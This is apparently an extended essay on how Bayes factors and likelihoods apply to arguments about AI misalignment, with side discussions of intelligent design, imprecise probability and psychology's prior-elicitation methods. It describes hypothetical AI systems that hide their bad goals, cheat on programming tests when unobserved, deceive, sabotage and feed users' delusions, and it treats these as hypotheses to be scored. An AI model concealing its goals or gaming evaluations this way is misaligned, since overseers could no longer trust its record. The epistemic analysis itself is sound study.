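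Suppose that strange conduct in unusual situations has a probability of 0.9 if a system has alien drives and 0.3 if it is benevolent. Strange conduct then favours alien drives by a factor of 3, and good conduct would have favoured benevolence by a factor of 7. A defender who accepts the first factor must also accept the second. Yudkowsky and Soares add that lessons from present systems may not carry over to superintelligence. This reservation is fair if they apply it to both strange and good conduct. Suppose there is an even chance that present systems reveal nothing about the question, and that in that case strange conduct has a probability of 0.3 under either theory. The factors then shrink to 2 and 1.75. If Yudkowsky and Soares invoked the reservation only when systems behaved well, they would be changing readings in the way the critics describe.

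### Whether unfalsifiability is symmetric

Kokotajlo objected to the word "unfalsifiable". He said it describes a symmetric relation between two theories, so if X and Y make the same predictions, Y is as unfalsifiable as X. A critic who prefers Y should say that their prior favours it, and that they expect to keep preferring it because there will be nothing to update on. In his view, MIRI's theory and its optimistic rivals make the same predictions until it is basically too late. He treated people's conduct as a separate question. He thought someone who dodges specific predictions and bets deserves less trust, and on this count he ranked MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who work on AI risk.

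In another discussion, a defender of the same view imagined a dog in a burning room. Someone who says the fire will grow and kill the dog is making a testable claim against anyone who expects the fire to go out. If the opponent agrees that the fire will grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive, they can't test their disagreement until the end. The defender thought the pessimists had likewise made plenty of testable predictions against people who doubted that advanced AI would arrive in their lifetimes. The critic whom the defender was answering had already said that the early correct predictions were broad, not specific to MIRI, and probably a better reason to defer to the futurist Ray Kurzweil than to Yudkowsky. A successful prediction shared by two outlooks can't favour one over the other.

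Another participant answered Kokotajlo by describing three theories. X implies that the sky is green, Y implies that it is not green, and Z implies that it could be either. The colour of the sky can refute X or Y but not Z, so one theory can be unfalsifiable while another is not.

The two positions are compatible when written as likelihoods. X gives green a probability of 1 and Y gives it 0. Z's wording doesn't fix a probability, but suppose it gives green one half. If the sky is not green, X is refuted and Z loses to Y by a factor of 2. Z can't lose by more than that whether the sky is green or not, whereas X and Y can each be refuted. Z is vaguer than X and Y, and we can see this from its own probabilities without choosing a rival theory. How much vaguer depends on how we list the outcomes. If "not green" covers nine colours, and Y spreads its probability evenly over those nine while Z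 spreads its over all ten, Y gives blue 1/9 and Z gives it 1/10, so a blue sky barely favours Y over Z.

Kokotajlo's claim is about Bayes factors. He imagined a theory that rejects all the reasoning behind Z but, like Z, allows any colour. If Z and this theory assign the same probability to each colour, the Bayes factor between them is 1. Z would lose support relative to a theory that predicts blue if the sky turned out to be blue.

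The same participant pointed out that a claim can be easier to refute than its denial. Jesus returning tomorrow would refute the theory that he never will, but no single day without his return refutes the theory that he will. Kokotajlo answered that each such day is still slight evidence against it. If believers spread the return evenly over the next thousand years, their theory's likelihood falls by half after five hundred years without a return. Collecting this kind of evidence against a prediction of catastrophe requires some idea of when its defenders expect the catastrophe.

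People who call the misalignment argument unfalsifiable may therefore mean that its probabilities are too flat or that they are too close to its rival's. In the five-outcome example, the diffuse reading is flat, but the concealment reading puts 85% on A and B and gives open hostility the same low probability as alignment by default does. A critic can argue against a flat reading by pointing to a bolder prediction that came true. This won't work against the concealment reading, because alignment by default made almost the same prediction. In that case Kokotajlo is right that both are equally untested.

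A theory that nobody can test yet may still be true. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, accepts that the arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but denies that this makes them wrong. *When is unfalsifiable implies false incorrect* gives the example of people who live in an underground bunker and know nothing of the outside world. They would probably conclude that things just fall down. Newton's theory that all objects attract each other would seem stranger and more complicated to them, and they couldn't see the objects around them attracting each other.

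Newton's theory makes exact predictions about moons and tides, but people in a bunker can't observe moons or tides. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in a closed room in 1798, so the theory is easier to test indoors than the example assumes. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* describes atomic theories as plausible speculation without significant support until the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. People who believed in atoms before then were right, but they had no evidence that justified being 95% sure.

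### Alignment by default as a diffuse claim

The critics' own explanation of AI conduct can also be criticized as vague. The book's supplement lists AI behavior ranging from cheating on programming tasks to antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person. They conclude that the list fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives, and therefore supports the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

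But the two sides are comparing different pairs of theories. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alien drives with the theory that it is easy to make AI nice, while their critics compare alien drives with human drives. Suppose the probability of an antisemitic outburst is 0.01 if niceness is easy, 0.05 if AI has alien drives and 0.10 if it has human drives. The outburst then favours alien drives over easy niceness by a factor of 5, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, and human drives over alien drives by a factor of 2, as their critics say. But it also favours human drives over easy niceness by a factor of 10, which is awkward for anyone who cites human drives to argue that AI will turn out well.

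Human conduct ranges from great kindness to genocide. If "human drives" means anything that some person has done, it covers all five outcomes about as evenly as the diffuse reading of misalignment does. When both readings spread probability evenly over the outcomes, the Bayes factor is 1 whatever happens. A system with human drives would also not necessarily have acceptable goals. S.K., who published a copy of the essay with replies inserted, remarks that aligning such a system could be as hard as it would have been to keep the Germans from embracing Nazism. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay thought that even one superintelligent human would carry a high risk of disaster, because that person would probably have selfish preferences.

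The essay does contain material for a sharper version. It describes the bad behaviour as rare, just as most people are not wildly antisemitic. To make this a prediction, the essay would have to specify which people the comparison refers to. An office worker with a manager nearby is a much better model for outcomes A and B than a ruler whom nobody can remove. If the comparison is to the office worker, the essay also needs an argument that an AI system would keep behaving like one after it became powerful.

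People who explain AI behavior by human drives could also say what behavior would count as inhuman. S.K. suggests as an example the obsession with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed. If these people would explain even that by pointing to some eccentric person, their theory excludes very little.

The essay's claim about training is more promising. It argues that people raised to believe that lending money at interest is immoral will reliably believe it, and concludes that "you do get what you train for". S.K. objects that people break the sexual rules they grew up with. The lending example is about what people believe is wrong, but a prediction about AI also has to cover what systems do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems feed users' delusions even though the same systems call this harmful when asked.

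The essay also attributes the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 to developers who released systems, observed problems and patched them. It could predict that when a company trains against a fault, the fault becomes rarer in later versions, including in situations the training did not cover. A fault that kept returning in better-hidden forms would then count as evidence against the essay's argument, which makes this prediction far more informative about AI than the remark that Hitler was human.

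### Opponents and allies

People often find their opponents' arguments vague and their allies' arguments clear. One likely reason is that every verbal argument leaves out auxiliary assumptions. Readers who share those assumptions fill them in without noticing and come away with a definite claim. Other readers see several possible claims and have no way to choose between them.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the reader who worried about a superintelligent human thought the case for doom didn't need alien preferences, since any goal that failed to capture what humans collectively want would be disastrous. This reader wished the critics had strengthened the argument before attacking it. Another participant replied that the strengthened version was a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would almost certainly reject. It relied on a premise the reader had added, and the critics had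 no obligation to guess that premise.

People also tend to lump their opponents together. If one pessimist expects open hostility and another expects concealment, someone who attributes both views to "the pessimists" will find that the combined view allows for everything, although neither pessimist's own view does. In one online exchange, a critic combined MIRI's statements with those of a research paper on AI deception and found that the combined position handled evidence badly. A defender objected that the paper's authors hold quite different beliefs from MIRI's, and the critic conceded the point.

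Partisanship alone would produce a different pattern. At outcome B, the open-hostility reading weakens the misalignment argument more than the diffuse reading does, so a critic who only wanted to weaken the argument would choose the sharper, open-hostility reading. Both sides sometimes choose a sharp reading of the other's argument. Barnett and colleagues do so when they say the theory predicts plots, and Yudkowsky and Soares do so when they treat a list of failures as a serious problem for the idea that niceness is easy. But Barnett did not call Kokotajlo's pessimism unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed forecasts.

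A few quarrels among people who know each other's work are weak evidence for a general tendency. In a related psychology experiment from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, and each group thought the study that agreed with it was better conducted. But the experiment measured how people judge evidence, not how widely they spread an opponent's predictions. A direct test would ask people on both sides to read the same two arguments and fill in a table of probabilities for each before anyone knew the outcome. If the tendency is real, people's tables for the argument they reject will be flatter than their tables for the one they accept.

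## The view that no reading is privileged

If people on both sides filled in such tables, we would learn how they read the arguments but not who reads them correctly. On one view, nobody does, because neither the words of an argument nor anything else about it determines its likelihood. Philosophers of science ran into this problem in an older dispute over whether an intelligent designer made living things.

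### A designer with unknown aims

In its most modest form, intelligent design claims only that some intelligent being made complex organs such as the vertebrate eye. Biologists often reply that many organs are badly made. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the example of the panda's "thumb", a crude spur of bone that the animal laboriously strips bamboo with. He thought an intelligent designer would have provided a better tool. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, notes that this assumes the designer wanted pandas to strip bamboo efficiently. Creationists can fairly ask how Gould knows that. But they don't know what the designer wanted either, so they can't say what we should expect to see if a designer existed.

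Sober starts from the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem's point that theories in general need auxiliary assumptions to make predictions. The laws of optics don't predict an eclipse until someone adds the positions of the earth, moon and sun. Likewise, the design hypothesis gives the eye's features no probability until someone adds assumptions about the designer's aims and abilities. Astronomers have independent evidence for the positions, but Sober objects that creationists have none for the aims. By "independent" he means that the reasons for an assumption must not presuppose the theory under test or rely on the observation that tests it.

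The second requirement rules out a trivial way of making any theory imply a known observation. Let N be any theory, such as one about the price of tea, and let O be the observation that an eclipse took place. Anyone who has seen the eclipse knows that the sentence "either N is false or O is true" is true. If that sentence is added to N, the theory about tea implies that the eclipse took place.

In an earlier paper, *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, Sober describes the missing probability as a weighted average over possible designers, some of whom would very probably have given the eye the features it has, while others would not. He concludes that we don't know this number "even approximately". Mount Rushmore is different, because we know a good deal about the sorts of things people make.

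### From the designer to a misaligned AI

The statement "a misaligned AI would do X" has the same gap. Take outcome B from the five-outcome example, in which assistants mostly cooperate but sometimes cheat. Knowing that an AI has bad goals isn't enough to assign B a probability, because the probability depends on what those goals are. An AI that only wants high scores on programming tests has a reason to cheat on them, while one that wants power in ten years may have a reason to keep a clean record. The probability also depends on whether the AI can cheat without anyone noticing and whether it realises that people are checking.

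Sober's requirements rule out some arguments by both pessimists and optimists. A pessimist might infer from an assistant's good manners that it must be hiding something, and then count the good manners as a successful prediction. The sentence "either this AI is not misaligned or it is polite" would yield the same prediction when combined with the hypothesis that the AI is misaligned. An optimist who says that a misaligned AI would have plotted against us by now is making the same kind of assumption that Gould made about the panda.

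Yudkowsky's expectation that AI systems would hide some of their bad behaviour is stronger because it predates today's assistants. His reason is that an agent gains nothing by striking before it can win. This assumes a system that plans ahead, which needs separate evidence, but it doesn't assume that any actual AI is misaligned.

The parallel with the designer of the eye is weaker here, because nobody can examine that designer, whereas people build AI systems, choose their training data and rewards, and can run the same system thousands of times. Researchers can test whether a system recognises an evaluation without assuming anything about its goals. Its goals are harder to establish, because developers know which behaviour they rewarded but the two sides disagree about which goals that reward produces. Knowledge of training therefore narrows the assumptions about a system's abilities far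 more than those about its goals.

Sober's standard may also be too strict. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) argues that the standard would exclude clearly valid everyday reasoning, such as a detective inferring from an emptied safe both that there was a burglar and what the burglar wanted. On the paper's account, intelligent design is testable but fails because it conflicts with the evidence and does not unify the facts.

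By this looser standard, a hidden goal that nobody predicted could still gain support by connecting observations that otherwise look unrelated. For example, an assistant might cheat mainly when it had reason to think nobody would check, and its apparent mistakes elsewhere might serve the same goal. But the detective draws on long experience of burglars, much as we draw on experience of people when we look at Mount Rushmore, and we have no such experience of misaligned superintelligence.

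### Rival frameworks and one record

In 2026 an essayist on the online forum LessWrong gave a mathematical version of the view that nothing settles the likelihood. The essayist calls a probability *canonical* if it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the earth is canonical even if nothing like it has hit us before, because everyone accepts the same mechanics and each new sighting narrows the range of possible orbits. The essayist argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because the frameworks assume different mechanisms.

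The essayist compares a framework to a programming language, which makes some explanations short and others long. Yudkowsky likens superintelligence to an incoming asteroid, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom likens building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The essayist imagines a language built around each picture. A story that ends in catastrophe is shorter in the first language, while a story in which institutions keep AI safe is shorter in the second. Each extra bit of code halves an explanation's prior probability. If both stories predict the history of AI so far about equally well, the likelihood ratio is near one and the evidence barely changes the prior odds.

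To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose one story puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and the other at 5%, and each framework states its favoured story in ten fewer bits than the other story. Ten bits correspond to prior odds of 1,024 to 1, so people using the first framework put catastrophe at about 90% and people using the second put it at about 5%. Evidence that favours the safe story by a factor of 8 only brings the first group down to 89%. The essayist doesn't conclude that any number is as good as any other, because the number of bits needed to translate one language into the other limits how far apart the two groups can be.

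The same observation can also move the groups in opposite directions. The essayist's example is a new AI model that finds many unknown security holes in software. One person may see this as a step towards catastrophe, and another as a chance to repair the software in time. Suppose two people start 10 bits apart and each observation changes the gap by 0.1 bit. If every observation narrows the gap, they agree after 100 observations. If 45% of observations widen it, agreement takes about 1,000 on average, and if more than half widen it, the gap tends to grow.

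But an observation has only one Bayes factor for any two fully specified hypotheses, so two people who compare the same pair must update in the same direction. The essayist's own proof uses this fact. People can update in opposite directions only if they group the detailed hypotheses differently or assign different probabilities to the same words, and the second is a disagreement about readings. Outcome B moves people who expect open hostility and people who expect concealment in opposite directions.

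The essayist describes the result as *partial identification*, a term from the econometrician Charles Manski. Suppose 80% of the people in a survey answer a question, and half of those say yes. Without assumptions about those who didn't answer, the true share who would say yes could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A larger survey with the same rate of refusals won't narrow that range. In the essayist's view, the record of AI is similarly consistent with a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe, and adopting a framework merely means picking a point in that range.

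Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* reaches a similar conclusion from an argument by the philosopher Alan Hájek. Anyone assigning a probability to a one-off event must first decide what kind of event it is. Extinction caused by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, a species-level catastrophe or an unprecedented transition in the nature of intelligence. Each description leads to a different probability, and *Not Even Wrong* finds no principled way to choose among them.

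A commenter on LessWrong objected that ordinary evidence bears on AI catastrophe all the time. People who argue about it appeal to models of algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and their opponents challenge those models with other facts. Creatures whose planet had never suffered an impact could work out from physics what an approaching moon-sized meteor would do. The commenter thought an ideal reasoner could likewise settle the question of AI catastrophe from information available today.

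The essayist replied that the creatures would agree about the mechanism, and that even a large amount of evidence does not help if it fits both sides equally well. The essayist conceded that frameworks differ in how accurately they predict some things, but argued that their parts are separable, so both sides can adopt the same successful account of economics and keep their different accounts of catastrophe. Even with a perfect simulation of the future, someone would still have to decide whether the result counted as doom. This last point is not a problem for a claim like "everyone is dead in 2100", but it is for "permanent loss of humanity's potential", since no finite stretch of history can confirm that a loss is permanent.

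The commenter has the stronger argument when the two sides share a premise. Suppose both accept a 60% chance of catastrophe if training gives AI systems long-term goals, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If experiments then raise the probability of long-term goals from 50% to 80%, the probability of catastrophe rises from 35% to 50%, even though no catastrophe has occurred. The essayist could answer that the two sides rarely share such premises, and recommends that they agree on some in advance.

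The essay assumes, without showing, that the rival stories fit the record equally well. In the five-outcome example, the concealment reading and alignment by default do fit about equally well, but the open-hostility reading does not.

### Whether ambiguity should cost as much as spread

If several readings of an argument remain plausible, someone still has to decide how to score it. Suppose one reading gives outcome X a probability of 0.9 and outcome Y 0.1, and an equally plausible reading reverses these. Averaging them gives each outcome 0.5, which nobody asserted. If a rival argument gives X 0.8 and X occurs, the likelihood ratio relative to the rival is 1.125 for the first reading, 0.125 for the second, and 0.625 for the average.

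The average is right for someone deciding whether to trust the author, who may have meant either claim. Someone who wants to know about AI can score the two claims separately, because an author's poor wording is not evidence about AI. An average is also right if the question is whether AI is misaligned in one way or the other, but the weights should then reflect how plausible each kind of misalignment is, not which one the author probably meant.

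Even where averaging is right, ambiguity lowers the likelihood less than spread does as observations accumulate. After three independent Xs, the first reading has a likelihood of 0.729 and the second 0.001. Their average is 0.365, about half the likelihood of the better reading. A sincere claim that X and Y are equally likely every time has a likelihood of only 0.125. With two equally weighted readings, the average cannot fall below half the likelihood of the better one, whereas the penalty for spread can keep growing. A critic who applies a new factor of 0.5 for each observation therefore penalizes an ambiguous author too heavily.

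Another option is to keep the readings separate and report every Bayes factor. This table does so for the five-outcome example. Numbers above 1 favour the misalignment argument, and numbers below 1 favour alignment by default.

| Outcome | Open hostility | Diffuse | Concealment | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Almost always cooperative | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.03 to 0.83 |
| B. Mostly cooperative, some cheating | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.27 to 1.17 |
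| C. Frequent cheating and deception | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 1.43 to 2.86 |
| D. Frequent sabotage | 15 | 10 | 2 | 2 to 15 |
| E. Openly hostile | 40 | 20 | 1 | 1 to 40 |

The readings support opposite conclusions only at B, so someone who favours none of them can still infer that A supports alignment by default and that C and D support the misalignment argument.

Philosophers have developed a general theory of such ranges, called *imprecise probabilism*. According to *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, it represents a rational person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, whereas orthodox Bayesianism uses a single function. The Cosmos Institute essay's claim that Bayesian probability requires precise credences therefore applies only to the orthodox version.

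*Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* itself defends an alternative that treats the word "credence" as vague and applies *supervaluationism* to sentences containing it. Under supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The same rule can be applied to readings, so "This observation favours alignment by default" is true at A, false at C, D and E, and neither at B.

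Reporting a range has its own problems. Someone has to decide which readings to include, and a single Sure Thing that gives B a probability of 1 would raise the top of B's range from 1.17 to 3.33. More evidence can also widen the range. A person who starts at even odds ends up between 21% and 54% after one B, but between 2% and 61% after three independent Bs. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the chance of misalignment exceeds 30%, neither range is enough to decide whether to take it.

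One can also refuse to score the argument until its author clarifies it. This is close to Sober's treatment of the designer, and it avoids blaming authors for claims they never made. But it puts no penalty on vagueness, since an author who never clarifies is never marked wrong, and one who clarifies after the outcome can pick the reading that fits. For judging what the evidence shows about AI, reporting the range of likelihoods across readings is the most honest of these options, provided that people list the readings before they see the result. Someone who has to act will still need to weight the readings, and should state the weights so that others can try different ones.

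### Degrees of truth

Averages and ranges both assume that each reading is either true or false. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) argues instead that vague claims have degrees of truth. He borrows an example from the writer David Chapman, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told yes, and then learns that the water is in the cells of an eggplant. The answer is true in one sense, but not in the sense that mattered to the person asking. Ngo thinks almost all abstract concepts are less well defined than water.

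He would also rather judge whole models than single sentences. "The earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre. But it sounds ridiculous to conclude that all points on the earth's surface are equally far from its centre, because there are mountains. We can say that a spherical model of the earth is useful to an astronomer but not to a skier without calling the model true or false.

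In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo reserves Bayesian reasoning for cases where people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one is exactly true. The five-outcome example has this form, but the dispute about AI may not, because "alien drives" and "human drives" could each be partly right about the same system. Ngo also thinks that nobody should be very confident about superintelligence, since nobody has a sophisticated model of it.

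Outcomes can be vague too. Williams (2011) explains in *Nicholas JJ Smith* that, on the philosopher Nicholas Smith's account, "bald" is vague because it is almost equally true of any two people with almost the same hair. "Frequent cheating" is vague in the same way. If a slight rise in cheating moves assistants from B to C, the factor for the open-hostility reading jumps from 0.27 to 2.86. A Bayesian can avoid this jump without using degrees of truth by measuring the rate of cheating and giving each reading a smooth curve over that rate.

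Wentworth replied to Ngo that words like "large" are ambiguous, and that a single degree of truth hides that people interpret them differently in different contexts. He would assign probabilities to the possible meanings of a sentence, as he would for any other unknown. Ngo answered with the example of a friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. He argued that if the friend never considered whether people who upload their minds to computers would count as extinct, there is no fact about which meaning the friend intended. Wentworth accepted that someone who knew every physical fact could still be uncertain about meaning.

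Ngo later objected that vagueness doesn't obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives "the earth is a sphere" a probability of at least 0.8 must give at least 0.8 to whatever follows from it, including the plainly false claim that every point on the earth's surface is equally far from its center. Wentworth's approach can handle this case, because the false claim follows only if "sphere" means an exact sphere. If the 0.8 is the probability that the speaker meant something roughly spherical, the speaker isn't committed to the false claim.

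Ngo concedes that he can't define degrees of truth, and a definition alone would not supply a likelihood. Someone who considers the misalignment argument 70% true still has to say how probable B is. But his example of the friend shows a problem with waiting for authors to clarify what they meant. An author who never considered whether strange drives would show in early assistants can't report what the argument implied about them. Any answer the author gives now is a new claim, and only future observations can count in its favor.

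## The view that rules can fix a reading

Psychologists often have to test theories whose authors never said what a given experiment should show. In *To Be FAIR* (2026), Van Lissa, Peikert and colleagues use the term "dependency on the author" for cases where outsiders can't understand a theory until its author explains it. The author can then answer any awkward result by saying that people misunderstood the theory. But outsiders sometimes find contradictions that the author missed, so Van Lissa and colleagues deny that the author is the final authority on what a theory implies.

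Some psychologists and statisticians follow rules for turning a verbal theory into a probability model, rather than wait for the author. They want a translation that other people can check, and rules that leave the translator little room to favour one side. They don't expect the rules to recover what the author privately meant.

### Weights as part of the theory

Wolf Vanpaemel argues in *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* (2010) that the Bayes factor's sensitivity to prior weights, which critics usually treat as a defect, is a merit when the model is a psychological theory in mathematical form. The model's parameters stand for psychological quantities, and psychologists often have a theory about those too. The weights, known as the prior distribution, record which parameter values are likely, unlikely or forbidden under that theory. Like MacKay, Vanpaemel therefore considers them as much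 a part of the model as its equation.

Suppose two psychologists use the same equation for forgetting, in which people lose a fixed share of what they remember every minute. One says the share is between 5% and 10%, and the other says it could be anything from 0% to 100%. A very precise experiment then finds 7%. The equation fits equally well for both, but if each spread probability evenly over the stated range, the Bayes factor favours the first by 20 to 1. A measure that ignored the prior could not distinguish their theories.

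By this standard, someone who says that AI systems will have strange drives, but doesn't say when those drives will show, has written the equation and left out the prior. Under Vanpaemel's approach, they would finish the theory before testing it. This is good advice if they have further theory to draw on, for instance about how training suppresses unwanted behaviour. Otherwise, any weights they write down will express a hunch about AI that the argument doesn't support.

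### Taking the scale from earlier findings

The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Neil Mclatchie give more definite instructions in *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (2017). They ask that auxiliary assumptions be simple and draw on any relevant scientific evidence.

The rule for the size of an effect starts from an earlier study. If that study found an effect of size E, a similar study could plausibly find anything from zero to about 2E. Smaller effects are more plausible than larger ones, because published studies tend to overestimate effects. Half of a bell curve with its peak at zero and a standard deviation of E captures both assumptions. The standard deviation comes from the earlier study, so the new data can't influence it.

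They apply this to an experiment in which 53 people held a hot or a cold pack and then chose a treat for themselves or for a friend. Of those who held the cold pack, 75% chose for themselves, compared with 46% of those who held the hot one. The effect is a log odds ratio of 1.26. Another team repeated the experiment with 861 people and found −0.26, a small effect in the opposite direction, with a standard error of 0.14.

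The second result has a probability density of 0.51 if temperature has no effect, and 0.020 when averaged over the half bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.26, so it favours "no effect" by a factor of about 25. A defender of the original finding might say that the true effect was always likely to be smaller. Halving E reduces the factor to 13, and dividing E by ten reduces it to 2.9, so the result still favours "no effect", but less strongly. The defender would also need a reason for the smaller scale other than the disappointing result.

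When no earlier effect is available, Dienes takes the scale from a logical limit, a method he calls the room-to-move heuristic. It can be applied to the claim that training against a fault also makes it rarer in situations the training did not cover. In an invented example, an assistant cheats on 30% of one kind of programming task, and its developers then train it not to cheat on other kinds. Cheating on the first kind can fall by at most 30 percentage points, so the standard deviation of the half bell curve is set to half of that, 15 points.

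If cheating falls by 12 points, with a standard error of 5, the data favour the claim over "no change" by a factor of about 8. If it falls by only 3 points, they favour "no change" by a factor of 1.9. But someone who sees the second result could decide that the claim implied a fall of about 3 points all along, and use 3 as the standard deviation. The same data would then favour the claim by a factor of 1.1, only because the scale was taken from the data being tested.

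These heuristics leave some choices open. *Supplemental Materials for ‘Bayes factors for mixed-effects models’* describes two ways to set the scale for an interaction, which is how much one factor changes the effect of another. One way starts from the model's intercept and the other from a main effect. Dienes and Mclatchie accept that other researchers may reject their model of a theory, which they say will lead to a scientific debate about what the theory predicts and why. For an argument about AI, such a debate would already be better than one in which nobody has written the prediction down.

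### What makes a test severe

Karl Popper held that a theory gains credibility by surviving serious attempts to prove it wrong. Van Dongen and colleagues propose a Bayesian version of this idea, in which a test is severe when the hypotheses exclude many possible outcomes and differ in which ones they exclude.

Van Dongen and colleagues illustrate specificity with two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, psychotherapy alone and psychotherapy with the drug MDMA. The vague hypothesis is that psychotherapy alone helps fewer than half of patients and the combination helps more than half. The specific hypothesis is that psychotherapy alone helps 20–30% and the combination helps 70–80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any pair of success rates. The vague hypothesis covers 25% of those pairs and the specific one covers 1%.

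If 5 of 20 patients improve with psychotherapy alone and 15 of 20 with the combination, the data support the vague hypothesis by a factor of 3.89 and the specific one by 16.53. However many patients take part, the factor cannexceed 4 for the vague hypothesis or 100 for the specific one. With four patients per treatment and the same proportions, the factor for the specific hypothesis is still 4.37, which is higher than the factor for the vague one with 20 patients per treatment. The specific hypothesis also loses support much faster if the success rates fall outside its range.

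Researchers can estimate how much evidence a test is likely to provide before they see the result. They take the absolute value of the log Bayes factor for each possible outcome, then average these values, weighting each by the outcome's probability. The five-outcome example compares alignment by default with each reading of the misalignment argument in turn, at even odds. The average corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 14 for open hostility, 3.5 for the diffuse reading and 1.2 for concealment.

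The concealment reading scores worst because its predictions are close to its rival's, not because it is vague. Demanding sharper claims would therefore not make the dispute easier to settle. The reading's defenders would have to find an observation about which they and the optimists make different predictions.

Vanpaemel later added that a severe test must put plausible outcomes at risk, since it is easy to rule out things that nobody expects. For example, an optimist who predicts that no assistant will seize a power station this week rules out something that hardly any pessimist expects that soon. Van Dongen and colleagues reply that Vanpaemel did not specify how many plausible outcomes a hypothesis must exclude, and left unclear how their plausibility relates to the hypotheses being compared. In the AI dispute, the two sides would also disagree about which outcomes were plausible.

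### How far translations differ

The psychologist Alan Baddeley's model of working memory includes a *phonological loop*, in which people keep words in mind by silently rehearsing them. Van Lissa and colleagues praise his description as clear but report that it allows at least 144 different implementations. For example, it does not specify how quickly information decays or in what order people rehearse it.

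A few unanswered questions can produce that many versions. Four questions with two answers each and two with three answers each give 2⁴ × 3² = 144 combinations. The auxiliary assumptions that the misalignment argument leaves open could multiply the number of versions in the same way.

Many versions could predict nearly the same thing, so their number is a poor measure of how much they disagree. A single change of definition can matter more. According to Van Lissa and colleagues, self-determination theory, a prominent theory of motivation, at first defined intrinsic motivation as doing something only for its own satisfaction. Its definition later also covered acts that meet basic needs, including the need to relate to others. Parents are intrinsically motivated to change a dirty nappy only under the later definition.

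In *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of translator matters. They interviewed six researchers at the University of Amsterdam, two each from social psychology, cognitive neuroscience and developmental psychology. Each expert imagined a typical small-to-medium effect in their field and assumed it was real and positive. They then placed virtual chips on a grid of possible effect sizes, putting more on the sizes they thought more plausible. Software fitted a curve to the chips, which the experts could adjust.

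Stefan and colleagues used these curves, along with a standard default prior, to recalculate 1,710 published results. Half were t-tests, which compare averages, and half were correlations. For most pairs of priors, the Bayes factors pointed in the same direction in more than 90% of tests. Agreement was lower with one expert, who expected effects close to zero, and fell as low as 87.7% for the t-tests and 77.5% for the correlations.

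The experts agreed less about the strength of the evidence. Stefan and colleagues called evidence strong if it favoured one hypothesis by more than 10 to 1. For many pairs of priors, at least 90% of tests fell in the same category, but for several pairs the figure was 80% or less, and the lowest figure for the unusual expert was 47%. Even so, no result counted as strong evidence for an effect under one prior and strong evidence against it under another.

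Large gaps between Bayes factors usually occurred when all the factors were large. For one combination of correlation and sample size, two experts' priors gave factors of about 110,000 and 60,000 in favour of an effect. The first expert's model predicted the data only 1.8 times as well as the second's, and nobody would act differently on the two results.

This is good evidence that experts can differ in their priors without reaching opposite conclusions. But before the experts began, Stefan and colleagues had removed most of the ambiguity by fixing the direction of the effect, its approximate size and the scale on which to mark it. That left mostly the spread for the experts to decide. Even then, three of them read "small-to-medium" as larger than Jacob Cohen, the statistician who introduced these labels, meant. They put more than 70% of their probability on average differences above 0.5,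 the value Cohen called medium.

The readings of the misalignment argument differ in a more basic way, because the side that outcome B supports depends on the reading. The high agreement in Amsterdam therefore can't be assumed to hold for AI. The closest parallel to the concealment reading is the unusual expert, whose model was so close to "no effect" that it took a large sample to tell the two apart.

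### Two theories of consciousness

Rival theorists can also write a translation together before anyone collects data. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of consciousness researchers, did this for two theories and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing an important part. *Integrated information theory* ties consciousness to how the parts of a network affect one another, and its proponents expect the relevant network to lie mainly at the back of the brain.

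Neither idea alone implies what a brain scanner should record. Proponents of both theories therefore worked with researchers committed to neither to agree in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure. The consortium then recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theorists had predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the image stayed, and lasting synchrony between areas there. The consortium found the lasting activity but not the lasting synchrony. It also found information about the images in the prefrontal cortex, though some features were poorly represented there. It generally found no second burst.

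Each side then explained why its failures mattered less than they seemed to. Supporters of workspace theory suggested that people who had already recognised an image might have started thinking about something else before it vanished. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the activity they had predicted correctly, and thought the electrodes might have covered too little of the brain to detect the synchrony. In 2023, after the first results became public, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiments had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core.

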